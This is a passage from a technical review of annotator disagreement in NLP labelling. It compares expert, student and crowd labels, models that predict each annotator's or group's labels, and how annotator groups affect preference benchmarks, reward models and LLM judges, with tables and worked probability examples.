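In the easier task, who labelled the data hardly mattered. The students agreed with each other much less than the crowd workers did, but their labels were just as useful. Agreement among the students was above 81 in three of the five batches but fell to about 51 in the other two, because two students had misread the instructions and marked every unmentioned aspect as "neutral". The majority vote removes this mistake if only one of the three students in a batch makes it. Gemma had nearly perfect agreement across repeated runs but the largest average loss, because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

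In the harder task, the average loss was larger where agreement was lower. Crowd workers often marked phrases that were too long or split one phrase into several, and models trained on their labels scored 8.1 points lower. Part of this loss may come from the number of labels rather than their quality. Student labels were kept only if a majority agreed on the aspect, the opinion and the exact phrase, and the final student and crowd datasets contained noticeably fewer labels than the expert's. A model trained on too few marked phrases will probably mark too few.

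The test also favours the expert, because the expert and the test set's annotators worked from closely related guidelines about what counts as a phrase, and no model was tested on students' or crowd workers' labels. This matters less here because the exact boundaries of a phrase are mostly a matter of convention, and the goal was to follow the experts' convention. It would be a serious objection if the task were to find out whose opinion of an argument is right.

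The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of annotators. In the harder task, training on crowd labels instead of the expert's lowered the score of MvP, a method built on the small language model T5, by 12.7 points, but lowered that of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 by only 6.0. Llama trained on crowd labels scored 65.5, slightly above MvP's 64.0 with expert labels. When Gemma was prompted with 50 examples, its score fell by 4.8 points with crowd labels and rose by 2.2 with labels it had produced itself. A model that can already do the task depends less on the labels, so poor labels lower its score less.

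### Whether the losses follow agreement

The table compares the experiments that allow at least a rough estimate of the loss from training on one group and testing on another. The first two rows give the own-group advantage. The estimates in the other rows come from a single column, so they may also include a general difference in how useful the training labels are.

| Experiment | Loss in percentage points or F1 points | Annotators per item in each group | Whose labels were the test |
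|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | 0 | Fewer women than men | Both groups' |
| Al Kuwatly and colleagues | 0.4 to 1.6 | 6 | Both groups' |
| Suvarna and colleagues | 2.9 | 3 | Members' only |
| Donhauser and colleagues, easier task | 0.5 to 0.6 for students and crowd | 3, against one expert | Experts' only |
| Donhauser and colleagues, harder task | 3.7 to 8.1 for students and crowd | 3, against one expert | Experts' only |

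Agreement predicts these losses poorly, except in the harder phrase-marking task. Majority voting and training on many items remove much of the random disagreement, but they don't remove a consistent habit, such as marking phrases that are too long, so the model learns it. The two students who misread the instructions were also consistent, but they were outvoted. If all three students in a batch had made the same mistake, agreement would have been high and the labels much worse.

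Only the first two designs can separate differences between groups from differences in label quality, and both showed almost no own-group advantage. But their groups were men and women, or people of different ages, languages and education, all recruited through the same crowd platform, and their models were small. No one has published a comparable grid for experts, students and crowd workers rating something as subjective as argument quality. The Dagstuhl and GAQ corpora contain the individual ratings needed to build one, but each has only a few hundred shared arguments, so a test set would have a few dozen items, too few to detect an advantage of one or two points.

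## Experiments with models that predict groups or individuals separately

A model trained on one aggregated label per item makes the same prediction for every group, even where groups disagree. Some researchers have therefore built models that predict each annotator's or each group's labels separately and combine the predictions only at the end. In principle, this avoids the performance loss from transferring a model between groups, for any group with labels in the training data. However, the model needs enough labels from each annotator or group to distinguish their labeling habits from noise.

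### A shared encoder with one output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, introduced the design that much of the later work extends:

1. A text encoder (here BERT) turns a comment into a list of 768 numbers that represent its content. All annotators share this encoder.
2. Each annotator has a small output layer that converts those numbers into the probability that this person would choose "toxic".
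3. During training, each label adjusts the encoder and the output of the person who gave it. The other outputs stay the same, so missing labels cause no problem.
4. For a new comment, every output makes a prediction, and a final step combines them. The original design takes a majority vote.

The final step can be adapted to an audience without retraining the model. Four of five students and two of five crowd workers called the earlier comment about voting for a plan toxic. If ten outputs reproduced those labels, a majority vote would give "toxic" for the students' outputs and "fine" for the workers' outputs.

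Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled them for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table gives F1 against the majority label, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | F1 | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
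| Shared encoder, one output per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Completely separate models did worst because each learned from only one person's labels. Sharing an encoder solved this with almost no extra computation. But the gain of 2.2 points over a single-output model may partly reflect a difference in how readily the models flagged posts. The single-output model caught 69% of hateful posts, but only half of the posts it flagged were hateful. Both figures were about 60% for the model with separate outputs. A higher threshold for the single-output model might have closed some of the gap.

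The separate outputs scored 63.2 against individual annotators' labels, but the single-output model has no such score, so we can't tell how much separate outputs reduced the error for any particular annotator, which is what matters for transfer.

On GoEmotions, the dataset of comments labelled for emotion, separate outputs did better than a single output for only two of six emotions. Some of the 82 annotators had given so few labels that their outputs had no positive training examples. Without the 29 annotators who had fewer than 1,000 training labels, separate outputs did better for four emotions, but the scores still largely overlapped.

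The outputs were more useful for predicting which posts annotators would disagree about. Differences among the outputs tracked the annotators' disagreement better than a single-output model's confidence did. But a model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well, so a team that only wants to find divisive posts doesn't need an output for each person.

### Group layers and the ecological fallacy

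Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether adding group membership improves this design. They added a layer for each group between the encoder and the annotators' outputs, so predictions for all women, for example, passed through the same layer. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people.

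As a control, they also shuffled annotators between the groups. This kept the extra layers but removed any real information about who belonged where. The table gives F1 on individual labels:

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people (23 annotators) | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |
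| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |

The differences were not statistically significant for any of the four attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues relate this to the ecological fallacy, the error of inferring a person's view from a group average. If 60% of women and 50% of men would call a comment toxic, a model that predicts "toxic" for every woman will be wrong about 40% of them. If the model has already learned from a woman's own labels that she is lenient, the average for women adds little and may make the prediction worse.

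This experiment therefore tested whether group membership helps when the model already has labels from the same person (about 22 per person in this dataset). The groups could still differ on average.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) reached the opposite conclusion with toxicity labels from the same source. They combined eight attributes, including politics, income and religion, and trained the model to give similar representations to people who label alike. Its F1 was 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with one output per annotator. They attribute the earlier null result to too few labels per person.

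Their own comparison had even fewer training labels, only about seven per annotator, and at least 891 people in the test set had none. The F1 scores are also hard to interpret. Because about 45% of the test labels were "toxic", a program that always answered "toxic" would score about 0.62, well above the model with one output per annotator. The attribute models also ranked comments better, so the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain the difference. But without a control with shuffled attributes, we can't rule out that the attributes simply helped the model recognise individual people.

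### Attributes that identify individuals

To test this possibility, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment in *Beyond Demographics*. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. They trained each version 30 times.

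For new texts rated by annotators in the training data, the annotators' attributes improved predictions slightly, and their identification numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the identification numbers alone. Neither helped noticeably for annotators absent from the training data.

The gains from attributes were largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique, and there was no consistent gain for people who shared a common profile. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can use it to learn her individual habits. This could also explain much of Zhang and Çöltekin's gain, since they used more attributes and most of their test annotators had also labeled training data.

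Identification numbers also helped the model predict label distributions. The Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual ratings fell most for texts that divided annotators. On four of the five tasks, the model with identification numbers did almost as well on these texts as on texts with more agreement.

Past ratings helped more than demographics in another experiment on toxicity. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, predicted individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey in their data asked, for example, whether people considered toxic content a problem. The table gives the results for the best of their four main models:

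| Information besides the text | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Demographics | 0.71 |
| Survey answers | 0.70 |
| Past ratings | 0.66 |
| Past ratings and demographics | 0.69 |
| Past ratings and survey answers | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.61 |

Past ratings reduced the error about twice as much as demographics did. Adding demographics to past ratings made the predictions worse in all four models, although the best result came from using all the inputs. This inconsistency suggests that differences of 0.03 mean little here.

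The relevance of a person's past judgements may matter more than their number. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used Reddit comments to predict people's verdicts on questions of social norms. Five of a person's earlier comments, chosen for similarity to the new case, worked better than either demographics or all of the person's posts together.

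### Why group information helps more with averages

Small differences between groups are easier to detect in averages than in individual labels. Suppose that 70% of all annotators but 80% of students would call a comment toxic. Knowing that someone is a student doesn't change the best guess of their label, which is still "toxic". If a model predicts probabilities instead, using 0.80 rather than 0.70 reduces its expected squared error for one student from 0.17 to 0.16. For the average of 20 students, the error falls from 0.018 to 0.008, because most of the individual variation cancels out.

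In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer this as an explanation for the conflicting results. They prompted nine language models and trained four, using three datasets on offensive or unsafe text. When prompted models received annotators' profiles and had to reason about them, accuracy on individual labels barely changed (0.587 without profiles and 0.588 with them). But mean squared error fell from 0.263 to 0.235 for group averages, and from 0.191 to 0.128 for the average of all annotators.

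The last improvement may have little to do with groups. A model that sees only the text gets the same input for every annotator, so its average answer tends to be close to 0 or 1. Varied profiles make its answers vary more, which could reduce the error even if the profiles were shuffled among annotators. Some evidence supports this explanation. Without profiles, the models estimated for 37.1% of items that fewer than 10% of people would be offended. With profiles and reasoning, that share of items fell to 25.6%, closer to the true 16.8%.

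The models' predicted shifts for each group are better evidence. Models that reasoned about profiles were better at identifying which groups tend to be stricter overall. It was much harder to predict how a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular item. Only the prompted models that reasoned about profiles were significantly better than chance at this, and by less than four percentage points.

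Wang and colleagues also found that no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels of the same item. But two groups can have opposite majorities even when group membership explains this little. For example, if 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of an equally large group would call a comment toxic, membership explains only 6.25% of the variation. Group information can therefore be nearly useless for predicting individuals' labels and still change which label best fits a group.

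### A mixture of experts

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents DEM-MoE, a model that lets similar annotators share part of the network. Its "experts" are small subnetworks, not expert annotators. The model combines a representation of the text with learned codes for the annotator and their demographic attributes. A gate then selects the two or three most relevant subnetworks, and the model predicts the rating from a weighted average of their outputs. No one assigns subnetworks to groups in advance, but training penalises subnetworks that duplicate each other.

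The researchers tested DEM-MoE on ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and doctors' communication with patients. The baselines included a text-only model, the fine-tuned Llama from *Beyond Demographics*, and Jury Learning, which uses similar information but the same network for everyone. DEM-MoE had the lowest MAE on individual toxicity ratings in every demographic comparison. It also led in all comparisons except race for offensiveness, and all except gender for doctors' communication, where it tied with the best model. Llama did best on safety, where demographics had little relation to the ratings.

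DEM-MoE gives all annotators absent from training the same default code, so only their attributes distinguish them. Xu and colleagues evaluated predictions for familiar and new annotators using the MAE of average ratings and the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual distributions. DEM-MoE matched or beat Jury Learning and the text-only model for both kinds of annotator. It improved MAE most on safety, and Wasserstein distance most on offensiveness and doctors' communication.

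These results may not contradict the finding that attributes don't help with new annotators, because DEM-MoE was compared with other architectures rather than with a copy of itself with shuffled attributes. Its advantage may therefore come from the network rather than from demographics. Toxicity was the only dataset in which most test annotators were new (the overlap with training was 40%, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets). On that dataset, DEM-MoE did about as well as the other models when predicting averages and distributions.

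### Separate outputs for annotators and targets

A group may judge posts about itself differently from posts about others, as the members and non-members in the study by Suvarna and colleagues apparently did. With four annotator groups and four target groups, a model could have 16 outputs, one for each pair, but many pairs would have too few labels. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) instead uses eight outputs, one for each annotator group and one for each target group. To predict how Asian annotators would label a post about Black people, the model adds the scores from the output for Asian annotators and the output for posts about Black people, then converts the sum into a probability.

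A final step gives each annotator group a weight. Gupta and colleagues gave all the weight to the group that a post was about, but a platform could weight all groups equally without retraining. The table gives macro-F1, which counts each group equally, on a hate-speech dataset. People had identified the target of each post in one test, and software had to detect it in the other.

| Model | Known target | Detected target |
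|---|---|---|
| Eight outputs, trained on all individual labels | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Eight outputs, trained on one label per annotator group | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Annotator's group added to the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Outputs for target groups only | 0.49 | 0.45 |

On a second toxicity dataset, the version trained on one label per annotator group scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 and 0.56 for the two baselines. The eight-output models also performed more evenly across groups. In the test with known targets, the share of hateful posts detected differed by 0.17 between the highest and lowest groups, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the baselines.

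Preserving disagreement within groups raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the hate-speech data, about as much as they varied between training runs. The larger gain over the baselines is more convincing, but the baselines differ from the new model in several ways. For example, the baseline that included the annotator's group in the text had about 100 times as many trainable parameters. A control with shuffled groups would show how much of the gain comes from information about who labelled the post.

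### Separating group differences from careless labels

Models with separate outputs can also learn careless or hostile labels as if they were real opinions. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove such labels before training. NUTMEG is a Bayesian model, so it looks for the most probable explanation of the labels. It assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that an annotator either gives that label or "spams", which covers both mistakes and sabotage. It estimates each annotator's spamming rate and each group's true labels at the same time.

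Suppose one student calls a comment toxic and two call it fine. The first student gives the group's true label 95% of the time, and the other two do so 60% of the time. If the two labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the students' true label is "toxic" is:

(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.89

NUTMEG gives one reliable student's label more weight than the labels of two careless students. It estimates a separate true label for the crowd workers, so it doesn't treat workers as careless just because they disagree with the students.

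Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated labels from 150 annotators, 20% of whom belonged to a minority. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one true label for everyone. They then varied the size of the minority, with a spamming rate of 10% and opposite true labels on 20% of items. The table gives the share of the minority's true labels that NUTMEG recovered:

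| Minority's share of annotators | 5 labels per item | 15 labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The figure of 0.72 is lower than the 0.80 that copying the majority's true labels would have scored, since the groups agreed on 80% of items. With a 10% minority and five random annotators per item, 59% of items have no label from the minority, so NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's labels for them from other items. Recruiting more members of the minority would help more than collecting extra labels from everyone.

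On real data, Ivey and colleagues trained models with one output for each demographic group and tested them on new annotators. Training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of politeness ratings for groups defined by age, education or gender, but not race, and made no significant difference for offensiveness ratings. They didn't test a majority vote within each group, so the politeness gain may come from splitting the labels by group rather than from detecting spam.

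The assumption of one true label per group also fits subjective labels poorly. If 70% of students sincerely find a comment toxic and 30% don't, NUTMEG must treat the 30% as mistaken. An honest student who usually agrees with the crowd workers would look careless. Since demographic attributes explain little of the variation between people, NUTMEG could discard many real opinions along with the errors. It is safer for finding a group's typical answer than for estimating how divided the group is.

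### Groups with no labels in the training data

A new annotator is easier to handle if they come from a group the model already covers, because the model can use its output for that group. That output should predict the group's average label reasonably well, but not the individual's labels. A few of the annotator's labels on similar items would probably help more than a longer list of demographic attributes.

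A new group has no trained output. The design by Gupta and colleagues can predict labels for a pairing missing from the training data, such as Latino annotators judging posts about Asian people, because it learns about both groups from other pairings, but it can't do this for a group that never appears. A team could instead reweight the outputs of existing annotators, but this can only reproduce mixtures of those annotators' views.

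Language models can also simulate annotators. Xu and colleagues asked a larger Llama model (70 billion parameters) to rate texts as people with given demographic profiles. On three of five tasks, its ratings were closer to real people's ratings than a constant prediction of the average was. They were worse than the constant prediction on politeness (an MAE of 0.93 against 0.85) and doctors' communication (1.02 against 0.87). Adding simulated ratings to the training data helped with offensiveness and safety, but randomly chosen profiles helped more than profiles selected for diversity. The benefit may therefore have come from more data rather than from representing missing groups.

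A team therefore needs at least some real labels from the new group, if only to check the predictions. As shown earlier, a few labels are enough to correct a constant shift but not a different ranking of items. Teams also need real labels when the groups are experts, students and crowd workers, because none of the experiments in this section gave these groups separate outputs, and a model can't infer how experts judge an argument from their age or gender.

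## Preference benchmarks labelled by two groups

A preference label records which of two answers to the same question an annotator likes better. For example, annotators might see a 356-word and a 53-word chatbot answer to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and choose one or call it a tie. These labels are subjective, and a few datasets include labels from two annotator groups for the same pairs of answers.

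Developers use these labels in three ways. The first is to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly. Reward models usually follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the model expects 73% of people to prefer A.

The second use is ranking chatbots by how often people prefer their answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that does this with votes from its visitors. The third use is checking automatic judges, which are language models that choose between answers in place of people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of choices when neither called a tie, while two people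 agreed on 81%.

### The two groups in MultiPref

MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two experts labelled each comparison on a five-point scale, from clearly preferring one answer to clearly preferring the other.

MultiPref compares crowd workers who have specialist degrees with other crowd workers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the annotators came from the crowd platform Prolific and that the project used their education to decide who counted as an expert. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The difference between in-house experts and an ordinary crowd could be larger than the one MultiPref measures.

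*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, which contradicts the dataset's assumption that annotators within a group do not vary. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies also disagreed widely, but the disagreement in MultiPref may have little to do with expertise. Expertise helps annotators spot errors, but not decide how long an answer should be. When Zhang and colleagues classified examples of disagreement in MultiPref, the length of the answers played a part in 38% and factual or other errors in only 14%.

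### How often the groups chose different answers

With two labels per group, a group has a majority only when both people agree. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these comparisons. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons, and on 14.4% one group called a tie while the other chose a winner.

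A model that perfectly copied the experts' labels would therefore match the crowd's labels on 76.4% of these comparisons. Across the whole dataset, the match depends on what happens when a pair disagrees:

| Rule for a split pair | Comparisons | Labels differ | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (both pairs unanimous) | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Always a tie | 10,461 | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
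| A beats B, B beats a tie | 10,461 | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B beats a tie, a tie beats A | 10,461 | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A beats a tie, a tie beats B | 10,461 | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The 9.2% in the first row and the 2.5% in the second count the same roughly 265 comparisons, divided by different totals. The 29.8% mostly reflects the rule, which counts a single vote for A as a win for A. Annotators chose B 1.78 times as often as A, and Jha attributes the changed ranking in the last row to this imbalance, because the same rule applied to B, in the row above, leaves the ranking unchanged.

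Jha found a similar pattern in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions answered by six models. The two groups were the benchmark's authors and the 58 experts they recruited, mostly graduate students. Both groups labelled 292 items, and on 246 of them each group was unanimous. The groups' labels differed on 30.5% of those 246 items, including 8.5% on which they chose opposite winners.

### The same results from a single population

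Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum for how often the groups choose opposite winners, because it comes from unanimous comparisons, which are easier. But real differences between experts and crowd workers could be rarer than that, since two people can easily agree by luck.

Suppose all four annotators come from one population, in which 80% prefer the same answer on every comparison and nobody calls a tie. A pair agrees on the popular answer with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and on the unpopular one with probability 0.2² = 0.04. Both pairs are unanimous with probability (0.64 + 0.04)² = 0.4624. They are unanimous for opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.0512. So among doubly unanimous comparisons, the share with opposite winners is:

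0.0512 / 0.4624 ≈ 11%

This is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref, although this example has no groups. The reversal rate alone therefore does not prove that experts and crowd workers differ.

Adding ties makes it possible to match both of Jha's main figures. If 65% of a single population prefer one answer, 16% prefer the other and 19% call a tie, the labels of two unanimous pairs of raters will differ on 23.0% of comparisons and name opposite winners on 9.2%. Fitting two figures by choosing two shares is easy, so a better check is how often two members of this population would agree, which was not used in choosing the shares. They would agree 48% of the time, and the experts in MultiPref agreed 49.9% of the time. This model ignores that real comparisons vary in difficulty, but it shows that differences of this size can come from having two raters per group.

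### Comparisons that could separate the groups

The individual labels in MultiPref would allow a much better test. When a comparison has two votes for A and two for B, both experts will be on the same side one time in three if group membership makes no difference, as in the earlier example with two experts and two students. This happened in the roughly 265 comparisons where the groups chose opposite winners. By chance alone, there should be about twice as many comparisons, or 530, where each group was split. A much smaller number would show that opinions divide along group lines.

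This is the shuffling test applied to four labels. Since each annotator labelled about 225 comparisons on average, shuffling annotators between the groups would be safer than shuffling each comparison separately. MultiPref has around 200 annotators, which allows many different shuffles.

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had already published a suitable comparison, namely how often two people agree when they come from the same group and when they come from different groups:

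| Two people | First question, all labels | Follow-up, all labels | First question, no ties | Follow-up, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 69% | 67% | 87% | 87% |
| An author and an expert | 65% | 68% | 83% | 86% |
| Two experts | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |

In every column, an author and an expert agreed at least as often as two experts did. When neither person called a tie, author-expert pairs chose opposite winners 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 18% to 19% for pairs of experts. If chance agreement is one third, as Zheng and colleagues assume for labels that include ties, the normalised cross-kappa is about 0.97 for the first question and 1.03 for the follow-up. Both are close to 1, the value expected when two groups have the same underlying views.

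There were only 49 comparisons between two authors for each part, so the agreement between authors could easily be seven points off. Still, the results are good evidence that the disagreement Jha found in MT-Bench is mostly ordinary disagreement between individuals. Many of the 246 "unanimous" items were probably labelled by just one author or one expert, since a single label is always unanimous and two experts agree on only about two thirds of items. The 30.5% difference is therefore expected, because one author and one expert disagree 32% to 35% of the time.

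Chiang and colleagues made a similar comparison, with less clear results. Two graduate students relabelled 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker Llama 2, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each. On the first set, the students agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, but one agreed with the website's visitors only 72.8% of the time and the other 77.8%. On the second set, they agreed with each other 79.4% of the time, and with the visitors 73.8% and 83.1% of the time.

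Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This is plausible, since visitors weren't required to check anything. But each visitor voted on their own question, so we don't know how often two visitors would agree and can't calculate a normalised cross-kappa. The students also had different instructions, so some of the gap may come from their fact-checking rather than from who they were.

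### Why both groups rank the models the same way

Despite this disagreement, experts and crowd workers ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. In MT-Bench, the authors and experts also agreed on the order of the models. Jha compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls with each pair of models they order differently.

The ranking uses each model's win rate, and each MultiPref model appears in about 3,490 comparisons on average. When the groups choose opposite winners, replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's adds a win for one model and removes one from another, but most of these changes cancel out over that many comparisons. Switching labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

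Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their changes in score is larger than the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps from the top of the ranking to the bottom were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's estimate, the pair separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping, so the ranking stayed the same partly by luck.

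More models in the same range of win rates would be closer together. For evenly spaced models, Jha estimated the probability that at least one changes place when the annotator group changes:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

With ten models, for example, each of the nine neighbouring pairs has about a 19.5% chance of swapping, so the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.805⁹, or about 0.86.

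The figure of 0.28 assumes evenly spaced models. It is too low for the actual six, because a single pair already had a 38% chance of swapping. With the real gaps, the same method gives about 0.6. Jha also resampled the comparisons, found a change of rank in 28% of resamples, and takes the match with 0.28 as support for the larger estimates. The match is probably a coincidence, because resampling starts from the observed differences between the groups, while the formula models new ones. The general point that closely spaced models swap more often still holds.

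It is less clear that the annotator *group* is responsible. Some of the change in win rates would occur even if two more experts labelled every comparison. Under the rule Jha used for the ranking, the labels reversed on 29.8% of comparisons and changed to or from a tie on another 15.1%. If these changes were pure noise and a tie counted as half a win, the change in a model's win rate would still have a standard deviation of about 1 point. By Jha's formula, replacing the experts with other experts would then change the ranking with a probability of about 0.4 for ten models and 0.99 for twenty.

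The actual standard deviation was 1.9 points, though, nearly twice as large. This is a better sign of a real difference between the groups than the reversal rate, because it suggests that one group consistently favours certain models. It is still not conclusive, because there are only six models and a few prolific annotators who prefer long answers could shift a win rate in the same way.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) provides direct evidence from a larger ranking, although it does not compare experts with crowd workers. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British people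 under 35 but tenth among those aged 55 and over.

Part of these shifts must be noise, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups had broadly similar numbers of comparisons, so noise doesn't readily explain why the shift was twice as large for age as for ethnicity. Older and younger people may also have asked about different topics. A model that is good at sports questions would then do better with whichever group asks more of them, even if everyone preferred the same kinds of answers.

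### Reward models

Jha expects a reward model to inherit disagreements that cancel out in a ranking, because it learns from individual comparisons, but did not test this. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons should average out much of the noise in them, as other trained models do, so the 23.6% difference between the groups' labels does not reliably predict how much two reward models would differ.

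Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref without separating experts from crowd workers. The models matched individual annotators' preferences 66.3% of the time when trained on majority labels and 64.8% when trained on every label separately. Their confidence was about the same whether annotators agreed or disagreed. A version that predicted a range of scores for each answer was about as accurate (66.4%) and better at identifying comparisons that divided annotators. Finding out whether the group matters would require training one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd workers', then testing each model on both sets of labels.

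### Automatic judges and the crowd

Jha did test whether automatic judges are closer to one of the groups. Three openly available models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons twice, with the answers in both orders. The order mattered a great deal. The judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the answers swapped places. The first columns of agreement cover only the comparisons on which a judge was consistent:

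| Judge | Reversed with order | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Crowd lead | Crowd lead, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 44.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5% | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Gemma 4 | 23.7% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points | 2.2 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. The 95% intervals for the consistent comparisons excluded zero, though Gemma's did so only narrowly (0.8 to 6.7 points). When Jha included all comparisons, the crowd's lead was smaller and two of the three intervals reached zero.

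Unequal noise within the groups could produce such a lead even if experts and crowd workers had the same views. Suppose a split pair counts as a tie, which is Jha's stated default. A judge matches 80% of the labels on which a pair agreed, but only 10% of the ties that come from split pairs. If the experts agree on 50% of comparisons and the crowd workers on 55%, the judge's agreement with each group is:

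- experts: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 45.0%
- crowd workers: 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 48.5%

The crowd leads by 3.5 points only because its members agree with each other slightly more often. Jha doesn't report how often they agreed. The experts were unanimous on 49.9% of comparisons and both pairs were unanimous on 27.6%, so the crowd's figure is probably no higher than 55% (0.276 / 0.499), assuming each pair is more likely to be unanimous when the other is. The crowd may therefore have agreed five points more often than the experts, or no more often.

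*RE-PO* (2025), a method for training on labels of uneven quality, estimated the reliability of each MultiPref annotator and found that most were reliable and a minority were less so. Splitting those estimates by group would show whether the less reliable annotators are mostly experts.

Jha originally attributed the crowd lead to label noise too, but later withdrew that explanation. If noise were the cause, a more consistent judge should show a larger lead, because unreliable labels reduce its agreement more. In the example, a judge that matched 90% of the unanimous labels would have a lead of 4.0 points instead of 3.5. But the actual lead shrank from 6.9 to 3.7 points as the judges became more consistent.

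Jha was right to stop relying on the explanation, but the evidence against it is weak. The steady decline appears only on the comparisons where each judge was consistent, and those differed from judge to judge. Across all comparisons, the leads were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, with no clear trend. Jha now suggests that these judges learned crowd workers' tastes from their training data, but had no information about that data and could not test the idea.

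In the study by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed more often with the experts, two students (76% to 81% of comparisons), than with the visitors (75.6%). Noise may again be a reason, as careful fact-checking probably made the students more consistent than the visitors. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed more often with the authors than with the experts on the first question (69% against 66%), where the authors also agreed more with each other. On the follow-up, it agreed equally often with both groups, which were equally consistent. But noise can't explain everything. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers one at a time, it was closer to the authors by 7 points on the first question and by 6 even on the follow-up.

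The format of a judge's answer can matter more than the annotator group. Jha asked one judge for a bare number instead of a short structured record and changed nothing else, and the judge's verdict stayed the same on only 47.2% of 500 comparisons. The change moved 146 choices from A to B and three from B to A.
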